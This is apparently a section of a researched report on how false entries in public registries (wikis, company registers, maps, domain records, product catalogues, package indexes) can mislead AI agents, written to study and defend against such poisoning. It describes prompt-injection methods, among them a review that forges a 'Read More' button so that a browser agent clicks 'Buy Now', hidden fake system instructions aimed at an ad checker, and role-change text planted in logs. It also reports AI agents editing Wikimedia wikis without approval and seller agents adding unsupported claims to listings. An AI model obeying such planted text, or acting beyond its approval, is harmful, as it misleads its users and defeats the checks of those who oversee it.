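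None of these accounts mentions anyone the edits misled. The agents wrote for other agents, and DseWiki probably had very few human readers. The agents were trying to help their readers, not deceive them, so this wasn't poisoning in the usual sense. But the episode shows that agents can fill a neglected registry with text faster than volunteers can remove it, and that other agents will consult it. An attacker who knew about the message board could have added false answers to it.

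The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, then searched its own sites and announced in October that it had found edits by agents it believed OpenAI had operated. According to Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026), none of the edits were on pages visible to general readers, and almost all were tests. Wikipedia allows bots to edit if their operators disclose them and the community approves, but nobody had sought approval for these.

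Greig (2026) reports in *Wikimedia Foundation* that agents also made more worrying edits, in which they tried to misuse a citation tool to fetch data from other websites. The foundation found no sign that the agents had stolen information or used its sites to coordinate with each other. But it warned that agents might make many misleading edits, which volunteers would then have to find and undo.

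## Company registers, address databases and domain records

Outsiders supply much of the content in company registers, address databases and domain records, although these registries look more official than Wikipedia and some have legal standing. These registries include free-text fields, such as a company's name, a label on a map or a note attached to a web domain. Many other services copy the data, so a false entry can reach people and programs that never consult the registry.

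The known victims of false entries in these registries are people, businesses and ordinary websites. None of the incidents involving company registers and maps is known to have misled an AI agent, so the danger to agents is an inference from older attacks. Researchers have gathered somewhat more evidence on web domains by testing what search tools for agents return.

### Company names that contained code

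In 2016 Sam Pizzey registered a British company called `; DROP TABLE "COMPANIES";-- LTD`. DROP TABLE is a command that deletes a table from a database, so the name imitated an SQL injection attack. Pizzey told The Stack, a technology news site, that the name was a joke and that he had deliberately written the command incorrectly.

A company name registered in 2020 affected other websites because it contained a web script, a small program that runs in a visitor's browser. The application cost about $15. The naming rules allowed the angle brackets that mark a script, and Companies House had to display the exact name. Other sites fetched the name through the agency's software interface. According to Security Boulevard's *Great British Prank*, a site that handled the name carelessly would treat it as blank and run the script.

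The script only displayed a harmless alert. The company's founder had assumed that nearly every site would handle the name safely, but some did not, and the founder contacted the few affected sites that listed a security contact. Companies House said the name could have put "a small number" of its customers at risk. The founder agreed to change it to "THAT COMPANY WHOSE NAME USED TO CONTAIN HTML SCRIPT TAGS LTD", and the agency removed the original even from scanned documents. The register now also replaces the name of Pizzey's company with "NAME AVAILABLE ON REQUEST FROM COMPANIES HOUSE", as Willison noted in a post with that title.

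A website can protect itself by treating every company name as plain text, but a language model has no equally reliable safeguard. In 2022 the government proposed a rule against company names containing code, but an instruction to a model can be an ordinary English phrase. Pizzey suggested to The Stack that the next project might be to see how normal a malicious company name can look.

The field can hold a short message. The replacement name has 11 words, and in the Reddit experiments about 13 words were often enough to get an invented business into an agent's report.

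A model might still ignore an instruction in a company name. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* provides a rough guide from 5,200 trials, in which 13 models read web pages with planted instructions. The models followed the instructions at most 8 per cent of the time when they received a page as plain text, and between 0.2 and 1.1 per cent of the time when the page kept its structure. Registers usually return a name in a labelled field, so the lower figures may be more relevant.

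Almost all the instructions the researchers found on the web were for the model to abandon its task. A company name that makes a false claim might work better, since models in other experiments accepted plausible false data far more often than they followed planted commands. Some web pages already combine false claims with commands. One template, found on 540 pages of a single site, described each page as the authoritative source on its subject and instructed models to trust no other source.

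Most of the planted instructions came from the sites' own operators. About 19 per cent of those in Common Crawl were in material from outsiders, such as job postings and comments. An instruction would also get into a company register through material from outsiders.

### False records on the company register

Unlike Pizzey, an attacker who can file false information doesn't need code. Tax Policy Associates' *How criminals are setting up fake banks on Companies House* (February 2025) described companies that had registered as banks but weren't regulated as banks. A company needs the financial regulator's permission to use the word "bank" in its name, but not to select banking as its line of business.

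The think tank wrote a program that searched for unregulated companies in this category with implausibly large balance sheets. It looked for at least £10 million in cash or another item above £100 million, and found 16 fake banks in three minutes. It also flagged a genuine company in the P&O group, which may have chosen the category by mistake.

Some of the records would pass an automated check that only confirms the expected information is present. One company gave an address in London's financial district and had reported £100 million in the bank for five years, yet it claimed to be dormant and earned no interest on the money. Another, 1 Stallion Ltd, filed accounts that showed £4 billion in assets and named an auditor. According to Tax Policy Associates, the auditor had never seen the accounts, which listed an audit fee of £888 million. A person or a capable agent might notice that fee,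 but a quick check for audited accounts would miss it.

A doubtful company can also get records in other registries. EULERM Ltd, which the think tank suspects is a scam, obtained a Legal Entity Identifier, a number that companies need for regulated financial transactions. An agent might treat the matching company register and identifier records as independent evidence, even if the identifier record was based on the register, as with the circular citation in the 6 Nimmt! case.

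Corrections don't always last. Companies House replaced the address of another company on the list, Crown FMB Ltd, because the company apparently had no permission to use it. The company changed the address back twice.

False filings can also affect companies that have done nothing wrong. In February 2024 a single account filed about 800 forms on 190 companies, according to City A.M.'s *Hundreds of ‘erroneous’ Companies House filings reveal widespread misinformation on big firms*. The forms appeared to show that the companies had settled loans secured on their property and that the lenders no longer had a claim to it. Fourteen forms concerned the supermarket Sainsbury's, including one about a deed from 1969, and 38 concerned the European arm of the investment bank RBC.

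The forms had no legal effect on the loans, and the lenders could still enforce their claims. Companies House blocked the account and promised to remove the forms, but they were still online in early March, about a month after the first filing. City A.M. could not establish who was behind them or why.

In March 2026 a security flaw put the records of every company on the Companies House register at risk. Neidle (2026) explains the flaw in *Companies House flaw exposed five million directors and enabled company hijacking*. A user logged in to WebFiling, the agency's online filing service, opened their own company's page, chose to file for another company and entered its number. When the service asked for that company's authentication code, the user instead pressed the browser's back key a few times and arrived at the other company's private page.

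John Hewitt, who works for a corporate services provider, discovered the flaw on 12 March. With Neidle's permission, he used it to submit a change to the details of a business Neidle owned. WebFiling issued a submission number and emailed the confirmation to Hewitt, so the owner of a hijacked company might have received no warning. The change had not appeared on the register by 16 March, but Companies House confirmed that unauthorized filings had been possible.

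The agency closed the service on 13 March and reopened it three days later. The flaw dated from an update in October 2025, and Kingsley Napley's *Companies House security issue* (2026) advised companies to check all filings since the start of that month. Companies House stressed that only logged-in users could have exploited the flaw. Neidle replied that anyone could get a login by setting up a company for £100. By 17 March the agency had no confirmed reports of misuse, and it said that nobody could have altered documents already on file.

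The table shows what an agent vetting a supplier could have read in each case. The cases include the cloned restaurant companies that Companies House investigated in 2024.

| Case | What the agent could have read | What the record would have hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Fake banks | A registered company in the banking sector with large reserves | It had no authorization as a bank, and the money probably didn't exist |
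| False loan forms | A company that had settled its secured debts | The lender could still claim the property |
| Cloned companies | A registered company that resembles a business the owner knows | The two businesses have no connection |
| WebFiling flaw, if anyone exploited it | An established company with a new address, director or set of accounts | A stranger had filed the change |

Abuse of the WebFiling flaw would have been the hardest to detect. In the Harlow Mill example, an agent could notice that the supplier was only three weeks old. A hijacked company would have the correct name and number and a genuine history, much like a software package after an attacker steals its maintainer's account. A human clerk could also have believed any of these records, but an agent could pay many suppliers before anyone reviewed its work.

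### A map edit that outlived its removal

Address databases confirm that a place exists, but usually not who does business there. City A.M. reported that the owner of a flat in Cardiff received tax bills for 11,000 Chinese companies registered at the address. The tax authority said it had found no evidence of fraud. An agent that looked up the flat in an official address file would have found a valid address but no information about the companies.

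Public authorities control the official files, so an outsider can add false information more easily to an open map. *Why you can't always trust your handy map app* (Nakashima, 2018) describes an attack on OpenStreetMap, which volunteers edit. In early August 2018, one user made more than 80 abusive changes to place names, many of them antisemitic. Another contributor reversed them in less than two hours.

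The changes had already reached Mapbox, a company that combines OpenStreetMap with more than 130 other sources and supplies maps to thousands of apps and websites. They waited in Mapbox's review queue for 20 days because its human reviewers had a backlog. An AI tool flagged and quarantined the changes, but a reviewer then mistakenly approved one, which overwrote the correct name. On 30 August, Snapchat users saw an antisemitic name for New York City on the app's map.

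OpenStreetMap removed the false name in less than two hours, but a copy was already in the queue meant to protect Mapbox's customers. The correction didn't cancel that copy, and the name reached those customers weeks later.

A misplaced delivery entrance might not attract complaints as quickly as an insulting name for a major city, and an automated filter would be less likely to flag it. An agent planning deliveries from a downstream copy of the map could therefore rely on a false location long after volunteers had corrected the original. This is an inference, since the recorded victims were people looking at maps.

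### False listings and planted phone numbers

Google Maps lists businesses, and members of the public can suggest many of the details. Nakashima describes a study with Google in which Danny Yuxing Huang examined hundreds of thousands of listings that Google had identified as fraudulent. Many belonged to locksmiths, plumbers and other contractors who wanted to appear local in several neighborhoods. Some created several listings at one address and then moved their markers elsewhere on the map.

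An attacker can also take over a genuine listing. In February 2018 someone changed the opening hours of Greg Psitos's flower shop in New York to "closed" on Valentine's Day. Psitos discovered that a stranger had controlled the listing for four years, and he took months to recover it. To draw attention to the problem, he then got Google Maps to list the shop as the home of CNN and Trump Palace.

The Valentine's Day change was only a false fact in an ordinary field, with no instruction or suspicious link. An agent asked to order flowers that day would probably have skipped the shop. The user would have received flowers from another shop and had no reason to suspect a problem.

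In September 2026, scammers were adding AI-generated pictures to business listings, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Maps Phone Number in Photo Scam* (2026). The pictures showed a real company's name with the scammer's phone number. One contributor had added more than 150 photos to the listings of unrelated businesses across the United States. Google displayed one of them so prominently on a roofing company's listing that it looked like the main picture.

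This scam might work less well on some agents than on people. The listing's phone field still held the correct number, so an agent that read only that field would get the correct number, while one that looked at the page or its pictures could choose the wrong one. Search Engine Roundtable describes a risk to people who call the wrong number, and doesn't report an AI assistant passing it on.

### Text hidden in domain records

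The domain name system (DNS) converts names such as example.com into the numerical addresses of servers. The owner of a domain can also publish text (TXT) records. Companies use these, for example, to specify which servers may send their email or to prove that they control a domain. A separate record, WHOIS, identifies who registered the domain.

TXT records can hold almost any printable text. For *Analyzis of DNS TXT Records*, Mertens (2019) collected more than 300,000 of them, of which about 186,000 contained email settings. Some of the rest contained web scripts, including five that would send a visitor's browser to a suspicious address. Mertens took the domain names from server logs and lists of malicious domains, so the results don't show how common such records are across the internet.

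In 2020 the security company Tenable found four domain lookup websites that displayed the text of records without making it safe. According to Tenable's *Cross-site Scripting via WHOIS and DNS records on multiple lookup platforms*, a script in a TXT record, or in the WHOIS field for the domain's registrant, could run in the browser of anyone who viewed the record on these sites. The sites that ran the script in the company name had made the same mistake.

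Interest in DNS text records revived in July 2025. DomainTools' *Malware in DNS* (2025) reported that someone had split a prank program into hundreds of pieces and stored each in a separate TXT record. News coverage then connected the discovery to AI. For example, Digital Watch's *Hackers hide malware using DNS TXT records* reported that attackers were also hiding prompt injections in DNS records.

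DomainSure, which sells domain services, objected that nobody had shown a chatbot being compromised in this way. It also argued that the records were useful only to an attacker who had already broken into the victim's network, because something there had to retrieve and assemble the pieces.

The point about missing evidence is correct. The argument about an earlier break-in applies to malware but not necessarily to instructions, because an agent might read a TXT record as part of its work. For example, a company's agent trying to find out why a supplier's emails don't arrive would probably look up the supplier's TXT records, and an instruction there would enter its input without any break-in. But few tasks require an agent to read these records, so exposure is probably rare.

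Experiments on security logs come closer to this situation. Logs often contain text that attackers chose, such as domain names and attempted usernames, and some companies use language models to analyze them. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) tested whether instructions in this text could mislead the models. Direct orders to override the model's instructions didn't work. When models classified events, the most effective attack was text that tried to give the model a new role. Models were much easier to mislead when they summarized logs than when they classified events or recommended a response. An agent that summarizes a supplier's domain records might have a similar weakness, but the experiments didn't test that.

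*ClaimMirage* (2026) examines how a claim about a domain, placed in the domain's own name, can change a model's judgment of whether the domain is a threat. An attacker can make such a claim just by registering the name, without access to a text field.

### Expired domains in search results

If a domain's owner stops paying for it, the registration eventually lapses and anyone can buy the domain. The security company Infoblox counted roughly 65,000 expired domains re-registered each day in the first half of 2026, according to TechRadar's *Even dead websites aren't safe*. Many of the buyers presumably had legitimate plans.

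The danger is that a site's links and search rankings can remain after the original owner gives up the domain. In October 2026 AIR Research Lab, part of a security company, published a study of this problem, which it calls "Web Hole". Lagonsin (2026), in *Web Hole attack targets AI agents via abandoned sites*, reports that the researchers tried about 2,000 searches an agent might make and checked some 6,500 sites. They found 36, about 0.6 per cent, that still appeared in search results although nobody owned their domains.

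Two of the domains, pyquestions.com and thestackoverflow.com, appeared in search results for programming problems, the first for a Python error and the second for a feature of a web-development tool. An attacker could have bought either one and posted malicious instructions there in place of programming advice, avoiding much of the work of getting a new site to rank well.

Antipov (2026) explains in *Домен умер, но поисковик о нём помнит* how the text would reach Claude. One tool returns search results and another downloads a page, then a language model summarizes the page and the agent receives the summary. A malicious instruction could survive in the summary and look like part of the advice. The user might not see the page or the summary, which makes the attack harder to notice.

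The study established exposure, the third of the five steps to harm, only for empty domains. The researchers showed that an attacker could buy a place in the search results, but they did not show that anyone had done so, and as Antipov notes, they gave no evidence of mass attacks through these domains.

AIR then ran a larger test of harmful pages that were already online. *Every Major Search API Fed AI Coding Agents Malicious Content, Benchmark Finds* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the researchers sent 4,719 ordinary programming queries to eight search services that agents use. Known malicious content appeared in 534 searches, and the rate ranged from 0.8 to 2.2 per cent across services.

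If each query went to all eight services, an average of about 1.4 per cent of searches returned malicious content. At that rate, an agent running 20 independent searches would have roughly a one-in-four chance of receiving malicious content at least once. Searches within a real task are related, so the true figure could be quite different. Lapsed domains were one of six kinds of attack in the test, and Faisal doesn't give their share. AIR sells security services, and outsiders can't yet repeat its test because it hasn't released the queries.

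Agents may also find abandoned or untrustworthy domains in their own instructions. Programmers often put placeholder addresses in examples for the reader to replace. *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the security company Manifold Security found such addresses in 359,000 GitHub files and 349 agent skills. Whoever controlled the domains was redirecting some visitors to scams. An agent that copied an example unchanged could contact one of these sites, even though the skill's author meant no harm.

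### Web addresses that models invent

Models sometimes make up web addresses, just as they make up package names. Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* describes a test in which researchers asked a model where to log in to the websites of 50 brands. The model named 131 web hosts, and the brands didn't control 34 per cent of them. Nearly 30 per cent of the 131 were inactive or unregistered, and another 5 per cent belonged to unrelated businesses.

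Attackers have begun to register web domains that AI models invent. SC Media's *Attackers exploit AI-hallucinated web domains through ‘phantom squatting’* (2026) reports two cases identified by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. One domain resembled a national postal service's and the other resembled a bank's. Different models often invented the same domains, so an attacker could predict which ones to buy.

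Attackers had registered these names, which makes them better evidence of a real threat than the empty domains in the Web Hole study. But the registrations don't show that an agent visited either site. A person might also have guessed the address, mistyped it or received it in a phishing message.

An attacker who controls a domain can also gain control of a software package. Maven Central, a package index for the Java programming language, uses domain ownership to decide who may publish, so whoever controls example.com can publish packages whose names begin with com.example. *Zombies in Alternate Realities* (2026) points out that someone who buys an expired domain can therefore gain the right to release new versions of packages that programmers have trusted for years.

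The paper compares this with a real attack on WordPress, a system for building websites. Someone bought a company whose plugins had more than 20,000 active installations and added a backdoor to new versions. On Maven Central, the attacker would need only the expired domain, not the former owner's cooperation. A coding agent that checked the package's name and history would find nothing wrong, because the attacker would have taken over both with the domain.

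## Product catalogues and customer reviews

Sellers write most of the text in a product catalogue, and nearly all of them write it to persuade buyers. This makes poisoning harder to define here than in a company register, where an address is either right or wrong.

By late 2025, some readers of product catalogues and customer reviews were AI shopping agents. Fortune (2025) described new features for Amazon's Rufus shopping assistant, a Google feature that handles checkout, and a ChatGPT tool that writes gift-buying guides.

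### How an agent shops

Shopping assistants typically work in two stages, according to *E-GEO* (Bagga, Farias and colleagues, 2025). Conventional search software first picks a short list of products from the catalogue. A language model then reads the listings and ranks them against the customer's request. Wording that makes the model rank a product higher helps the seller only if the product reaches the short list. After the ranking, some agents also open product pages, read reviews and place an order.

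The model may receive very little information about each product. A sample record on a poster by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues lists a toothpaste's title, price, rating (4.5) and number of reviews (44,311), along with three labels that show whether it is sponsored, recommended by the shop or running out.

| Field | Who writes it | How an attacker could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Title, description, attributes and price | Seller | Exaggerate, invent a feature or hide an instruction |
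| Review text | Customers | Make false claims or imitate part of the page |
| Average rating and number of reviews | Platform, from customers' ratings | Shift both with fake ratings |
| Position in the results, "sponsored" and "overall pick" labels | Platform | Little directly, though sellers can pay for placement |

*Who Pays the Price?* (2026), which tests attacks on web agents, makes much the same division. In its tests, attackers can control reviews, their ratings and details that sellers provide, but not the shop's software or payment system.

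### What changes an agent's choice

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Besbes and colleagues built a mock shop where an agent chose one of eight products. They varied positions, prices, ratings and labels at random to measure the effect of each. The table shows what happens to a product that the agent would otherwise choose 10 per cent of the time.

| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
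|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Average rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

Position also strongly affected which products the agents chose. Claude Sonnet 4 became five times as likely to choose one product when that product moved from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference.

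The rating is the easiest of these influences for an outsider to manipulate. If a product averages 4.5 stars over 100 ratings and the shop displays a simple average, an attacker needs 25 fake five-star ratings to raise it to 4.6. The same increase would take about 11,000 for the toothpaste with 44,311 reviews, so new products are much easier targets.

The agents in this experiment chose from a single page and didn't read any reviews. The models are also more than a year old, and the researchers found that a model update can change which products an agent favors.

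### Rewording a listing

Sellers can also rewrite their descriptions to suit the model, a practice known as generative engine optimization (GEO). Besbes and colleagues tested this by having a second model advise one seller. This second model received the page, the product's features and each competitor's market share, and it rewrote the description without inventing features.

After the rewrites, the product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points when Claude Sonnet 4 was the buyer, 5.6 points for GPT-4.1 and 4.8 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The change wasn't statistically significant in 75 per cent of the combinations of product category and model. A few gains were very large, including 23.6 points for a phone cover when Gemini was the buyer.

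Bagga and colleagues ran a larger test with 2,000 shopping requests adapted from Reddit posts, each paired with ten Amazon listings. They asked several models to rewrite one listing so that an AI system would rank it higher. Rewrites by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised a listing by a little over half a place on average across five ranking models, while rewrites by GPT-4o-mini lowered it by about a third of a place.

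Common marketing advice didn't help much. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 fifteen styles to try, such as an authoritative tone or the language of advertising, and eleven did worse than the simple request. A program that repeatedly revised the instructions for rewriting, based on the results, did much better than any of them.

*GEO-Bench* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 methods for raising an item's rank, using 729 items, most of them products. The most effective method succeeded because it, too, used feedback from the ranking model. One model proposed additions to an item's description, and the attacker tested each on the ranking model and developed the best ones further. This moved 24 per cent of items to first place, and the average gain was equivalent to about 1.6 places in a list of ten.

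The best ordinary rewrite, made without using the ranking model, moved 22 per cent of products to first place. Suffixes calculated from the model's internal workings often look garbled, and they moved at most 10 per cent to first place. These suffixes were created with one prompt and tested with a different one, as would probably happen in a real attack.

These figures come from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. The strongest method gained only about half as much on GPT-4o-mini. The results also depend on the test conditions. One set of suffixes appeared five times as effective in its inventors' own test as in the shared one.

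In one example from *SCI-Defense* (2026), a hose rose from tenth place to first after the researchers added text that argued for choosing it.

### What one sentence is worth

In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured how much money the customer might lose, which a change in ranking doesn't show. They showed models two products with the same rating and comparable specifications, and added a sentence to one description. They then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time.

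If S(g) is the share of trials in which the model chooses the product with the added sentence at a price g per cent higher, the sentence's value is

price-equivalent = the smallest g for which S(g) ≤ 1/2

Models tend to pick the first option, so the researchers switched the order of the products and the position of the sentence equally often. The table gives results for headphones.

| Added sentence | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Llama-3.3-70B |
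|---|---|---|---|
| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." | 12.9% | 1.8% | 13.4% |
| "Recommended by audio experts." | 19.8% | 1.6% | 14.0% |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it." (the other product: "1 out of 10 buyers returns it.") | 22.3% | 7.6% | 0% |
| "Only a few left in stock." | 1.6% | 0% or less | 0% |

The best-seller claim affected GPT-4o's choices about as much as a $17 price difference on a $130 pair of headphones. The sentence about buyers who keep the product had an even larger effect, although both descriptions gave the same return rate.

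The relevance of the experts' field also mattered. With GPT-4o, a recommendation by "audio experts" was worth only 1.9 per cent on a coffee machine, compared with 21.6 per cent for a recommendation by suitable experts.

The claims may have influenced Claude Sonnet more than its low figures suggest, because it reacted strongly to price and a small price increase could outweigh a claim's effect. The test also used only six pairs of headphones and six pairs of coffee machines. Real products differ in more ways, which would also affect a model's choice.

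### A fake button in a review

A reviewer can make an agent buy something without persuading it that the product is good. Choi and colleagues, who also forged author names to deceive coding agents, did this with a review that imitated a button.

Suppose a user asks a browser agent to summarize a product's reviews. A tool turns the page into a simplified list for the model and numbers each element in order, so the real "Buy Now" button might be ref_3. The tool keeps a private map from these numbers to the actual buttons.

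The attacker's review contains a line in the same format, describing a "Read More" button that is also numbered ref_3. The model treats this as a real button and tries to click it to see the rest of the review. The tool looks up ref_3 in its map and clicks "Buy Now", although the model is still working on the summary and has not decided to buy anything.

The attack worked on Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and Nanobrowser. Antigravity also identifies buttons by their screen coordinates, but the attacker could forge those too. The attack failed on ChatGPT Atlas, which uses random codes instead of consecutive numbers.

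The attacker needs no access beyond an ordinary customer account, but must know how the agent formats pages and predict the number of the "Buy Now" button. The shop must also accept orders with one click, as in the demonstration Choi describes in *Agent Data Injection*. A separate payment page would presumably have stopped the purchase, unless the agent went on to complete the payment.

Asking the user for approval didn't prevent the purchase. Choi and colleagues report that Claude in Chrome asked before clicking but didn't say which button it meant to click. *Agent Data Injection*, an analysis by the Vietnamese technology company FPT IS, instead describes a plan that the user approves before the agent reads the page. The two accounts may refer to different versions or settings. In both, the user didn't see that the agent was about to buy something.

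The attack on Claude in Chrome still succeeded when the researchers repeated it in July 2026 with two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to FPT IS. Opus 4.8 recognized the trick after placing the order and refused to click "OK", but that button only closed the confirmation message.

FPT IS reports no known criminal use of the attack. The researchers told the companies about it in January 2026 and had not heard of any fix by July.

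### Hidden text for an advertisement checker

Some planted text targets the AI system that decides what shoppers may see. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026, describes a scam page that advertised "military glasses" with a false discount and invented customer comments. The page's code contained hidden text intended for an automated advertisement reviewer. This text was written to look like new system instructions. It included a statement that a compliance team had already validated the advertisement, and it repeated the word "APPROVED".

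Unit 42 first reported the page in December 2025 and believes it was the first known attempt of this kind on the live web. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack got past a working advertisement checker. The page shows that a scammer thought the method was worth trying, but not that it works.

Of the five steps from planting to harm, this attack targets insertion. The checker is supposed to keep the scam out, and if it fails, the likely victims are people who see the advertisement. An agent shopping for someone might also find the product, and the discount and comments could mislead it even if it ignored the hidden text.

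### Where persuasion becomes poisoning

A hidden command is the clearest case of poisoning, even if the product is excellent, because it gives the shopper no information about the product and works only if the AI system follows instructions from someone who has no right to give them.

A false product attribute is also poisoning, even though it contains no command and anyone can read it. The Chinese state broadcaster CCTV demonstrated the danger in March 2026 with an invented wristband called Apollo-9. According to China Daily, its supposed features included "quantum-entanglement sensors" and a blood glucose monitor that worked without piercing the skin.

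China Media Project (2026) describes how an industry insider produced the campaign with openly sold software, adding reviews by fictional customers and praise from nonexistent experts. A popular chatbot soon recommended the wristband, and three days later several platforms did too. The false claims appeared in web articles, so the case doesn't show how a shop's own catalogue would have handled them. *Chinese Watchdogs Vow to Crack Down on Consumer Rights Breaches* (Zhang, 2026) reports that China's market regulator promised to investigate the violations shown in the program, which also covered subjects such as food safety.

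False product information could do more harm in a shared database of barcodes, foods or medicines, for example if an entry leaves out an allergen. The shopping experiments described here didn't test such databases.

True but flattering descriptions are harder to judge. Caixin Global (2026) distinguishes a benign form of GEO from the mass of false information that people in China call "poisoning". Sellers can reasonably argue that they have always tried to present their products well, and that a description written for keyword search may omit information an agent needs.

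Mirakl's *Why retailers with marketplaces are winning the AI shopping war* gives the example of a runner who wants shoes that won't hurt their knees. A listing that mentions cushioning helps an AI agent find a suitable pair. Mirakl has a commercial interest in this argument, but the example is sound.

Bagga and colleagues offer some evidence for the sellers' side. They asked the ranking models to flag listings that looked misleading or manipulative. Obvious manipulation then counted against a listing, and the program that searched for better rewrites tended to produce ordinary prose. They conclude that the remaining gains came from real improvements in the text. But a model that sees only the listing can't check whether a plausible feature exists, so this rule would do little against well-written false claims.

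Platforms have a good reason not to ban persuasive language altogether, since relying on filters to detect it would penalize many sellers who had done nothing unusual. Nimase and colleagues tested an AI judge designed to detect text meant to influence a ranking. When set to flag 6 per cent of the original descriptions, it caught only 10 per cent of rewrites in an authoritative tone. A keyword filter was better at catching other methods, but the two filters together flagged 10 per cent of the originals.

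Platforms themselves also influence agents. In the mock shop, the "overall pick" label raised a product's chance of being selected far more than the average rewrite did. A rule about sellers' wording would not cover such labels, and a shop could use them to favor products that earn it a higher commission.

There is still a case for limiting manipulation. Buecheler and colleagues cite earlier work in which sellers used page text to promote their own products and discredit competing ones. Each seller had a reason to do this, but as more of them did, the AI search assistants recommended all the products less often.

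Buecheler and colleagues count a seller's claim as persuasion only if it is true, which is a sensible test as long as shoppers can also read the text. By that standard, a true best-seller claim is persuasion even if it leads an agent to overpay by 12 per cent. The agent has still served its user poorly, but its developer is better placed to fix that than those who set rules for sellers.

The standard is harder to apply when sellers leave the writing to AI. *Toolflation* (2026) reports that seller agents in simulated markets for software tools began optimizing their descriptions on their own. The seller agents ran on recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and AI judges checked the descriptions for unsupported claims. A seller who asks a model for a more convincing description could therefore unknowingly publish a false claim about a product.

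## How registries screen entries and what planting one costs

Most public registries publish entries first and examine them later, if at all. Checks before publication determine whether a planted entry gets in, and the speed of removal determines how many agents read it. Together they set the cost of an attack, which is usually low.

### Names that package indexes refuse

PyPI and npm both check the name of a new package before they accept it. A forum discussion of *PEP 752*, a proposal for reserving groups of package names, quotes PyPI's reasons for refusing a name: it clashes with a module that comes with Python, looks too much like an existing project's name, or is on a list of names that PyPI's administrators have prohibited. One prohibited name is requirements.txt. Programmers often list the packages they need in a file of that name, and anyone who leaves "-r" out of the install command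 asks PyPI for a package called requirements.txt instead.

PyPI keeps its list of prohibited names secret. A member of Python's discussion forum asked whether it would be published and was told that there were no plans to do so, and that roughly 90 per cent of the names came from spam. An attacker can still check whether a name is prohibited by trying to register it.

These rules already block many of the names that models invent. In April 2026 Churilov sent PyPI more than 100 invented Python names, and PyPI replied that 41 of them could still be registered. In *Slopsquatting for the common good*, a programmer describes a volunteer project to protect likely names beginning with "mcp-" before attackers take them. Another forum member replied that asking PyPI to prohibit the names would be less work. Both approaches require someone to guess the names before an attacker registers them.

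npm removes dots, dashes and underscores from a new name and refuses it if the result matches an existing package. The crossenv attack of 2017 would fail this test, because the name differs from cross-env only by a hyphen. A publisher whose name npm refuses can put their own username in front of it at no charge, as in @ceejbot/json-stream, the example in npm's *New package moniker rules*. This doesn't help an attacker much, since an agent that asks for json-stream won't receive the package with the prefix. But the comparison ignores only punctuation, so a name with one changed letter gets past it.

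PyPI also flags likely typosquats when someone creates a project (PyPI, 2025), but a flag doesn't always lead to removal. In the forum thread *Typo squatting on PyPI*, a person who handles such cases says that PyPI's policies don't clearly cover attacks that might happen in the future. Copies of well-known projects, such as the new imitations of `requests` that turn up every week, are easier to rule on. They leave other suspicious-looking projects alone until there is a clear sign of abuse.

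That is fair to honest publishers, but an attacker can exploit it by uploading a harmless package, waiting, and adding malicious code in a later version. PyPI has blocked a related attack. Since July 2026 it has refused new files for any release more than 14 days old, according to PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026). Someone who steals a maintainer's account can no longer add a malicious file to an old version that people already trust, but they can still publish a new version.

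### npm's five-minute scan

GitHub reported in April 2026 that npm receives more than 30,000 packages a day and that hundreds of them contain malicious code. At that time npm scanned every version, but a person confirmed each detection before GitHub acted. GitHub's reason was that even a 1 per cent false-positive rate would disrupt hundreds of legitimate publishers a day.

Three months later npm moved the scan ahead of publication. GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026) says a new package typically becomes installable after about five minutes, or 15 minutes or more at busy times. npm publishes the package, holds it for a person to review, or blocks it. The publisher may be able to appeal a block.

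OpenSourceMalware's *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?* welcomes npm's move to scan packages before publishing them, because a malicious package does no harm if nobody can install it. It says malicious packages used to stay up for between six minutes and six weeks. But npm hasn't published the scanner's detection rate or false-positive rate, and OpenSourceMalware assumes it is the same scanner that had been missing malware before. It expects the scan to stop crude attacks, such as code that openly sends passwords to a known malicious address, but not packages whose first version is clean or that wait before doing anything.

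OpenSourceMalware also argues that npm must now be blocking packages automatically, because people couldn't review hundreds of detections a day and still decide in five minutes. That may be right, but a typical wait of five minutes doesn't rule out human review. The figure covers all packages, most of which are clean, and npm can hold a suspicious one for longer.

False positives matter because harmless packages far outnumber malicious ones. Suppose that 300 of npm's 30,000 daily packages are malicious. A scanner that wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones raises 297 false alarms a day, so even if it catches every attack, about half of its alarms hit honest publishers. The system that Toda and Mori built for PyPI did much better in tests on 500 malicious and 2,500 harmless packages, catching 98.4 per cent of the malicious ones and wrongly flagging 0.08 per cent of the others. At those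 rates, it would catch 295 of the 300 malicious packages in the npm example and raise 24 false alarms a day.

The 0.08 per cent represents only two packages, however, so the true rate could easily be three times as high. The system took a median of 4.5 minutes per package on a server with one high-end graphics processor. If each server examined one package at a time, npm would need more than 90 of them. Attackers who knew an index used the system would test their code against it first.

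Some legitimate packages, such as tools for testing a company's defenses, look like malware to any scanner. npm now asks their maintainers to declare this in the package and include a file explaining its legitimate use. Later versions can't drop the declaration. OpenSourceMalware objects that no attacker will make one, so only honest maintainers do the extra work. But if most legitimate security tools include the declaration, npm might be able to be stricter with undeclared packages that behave like them.

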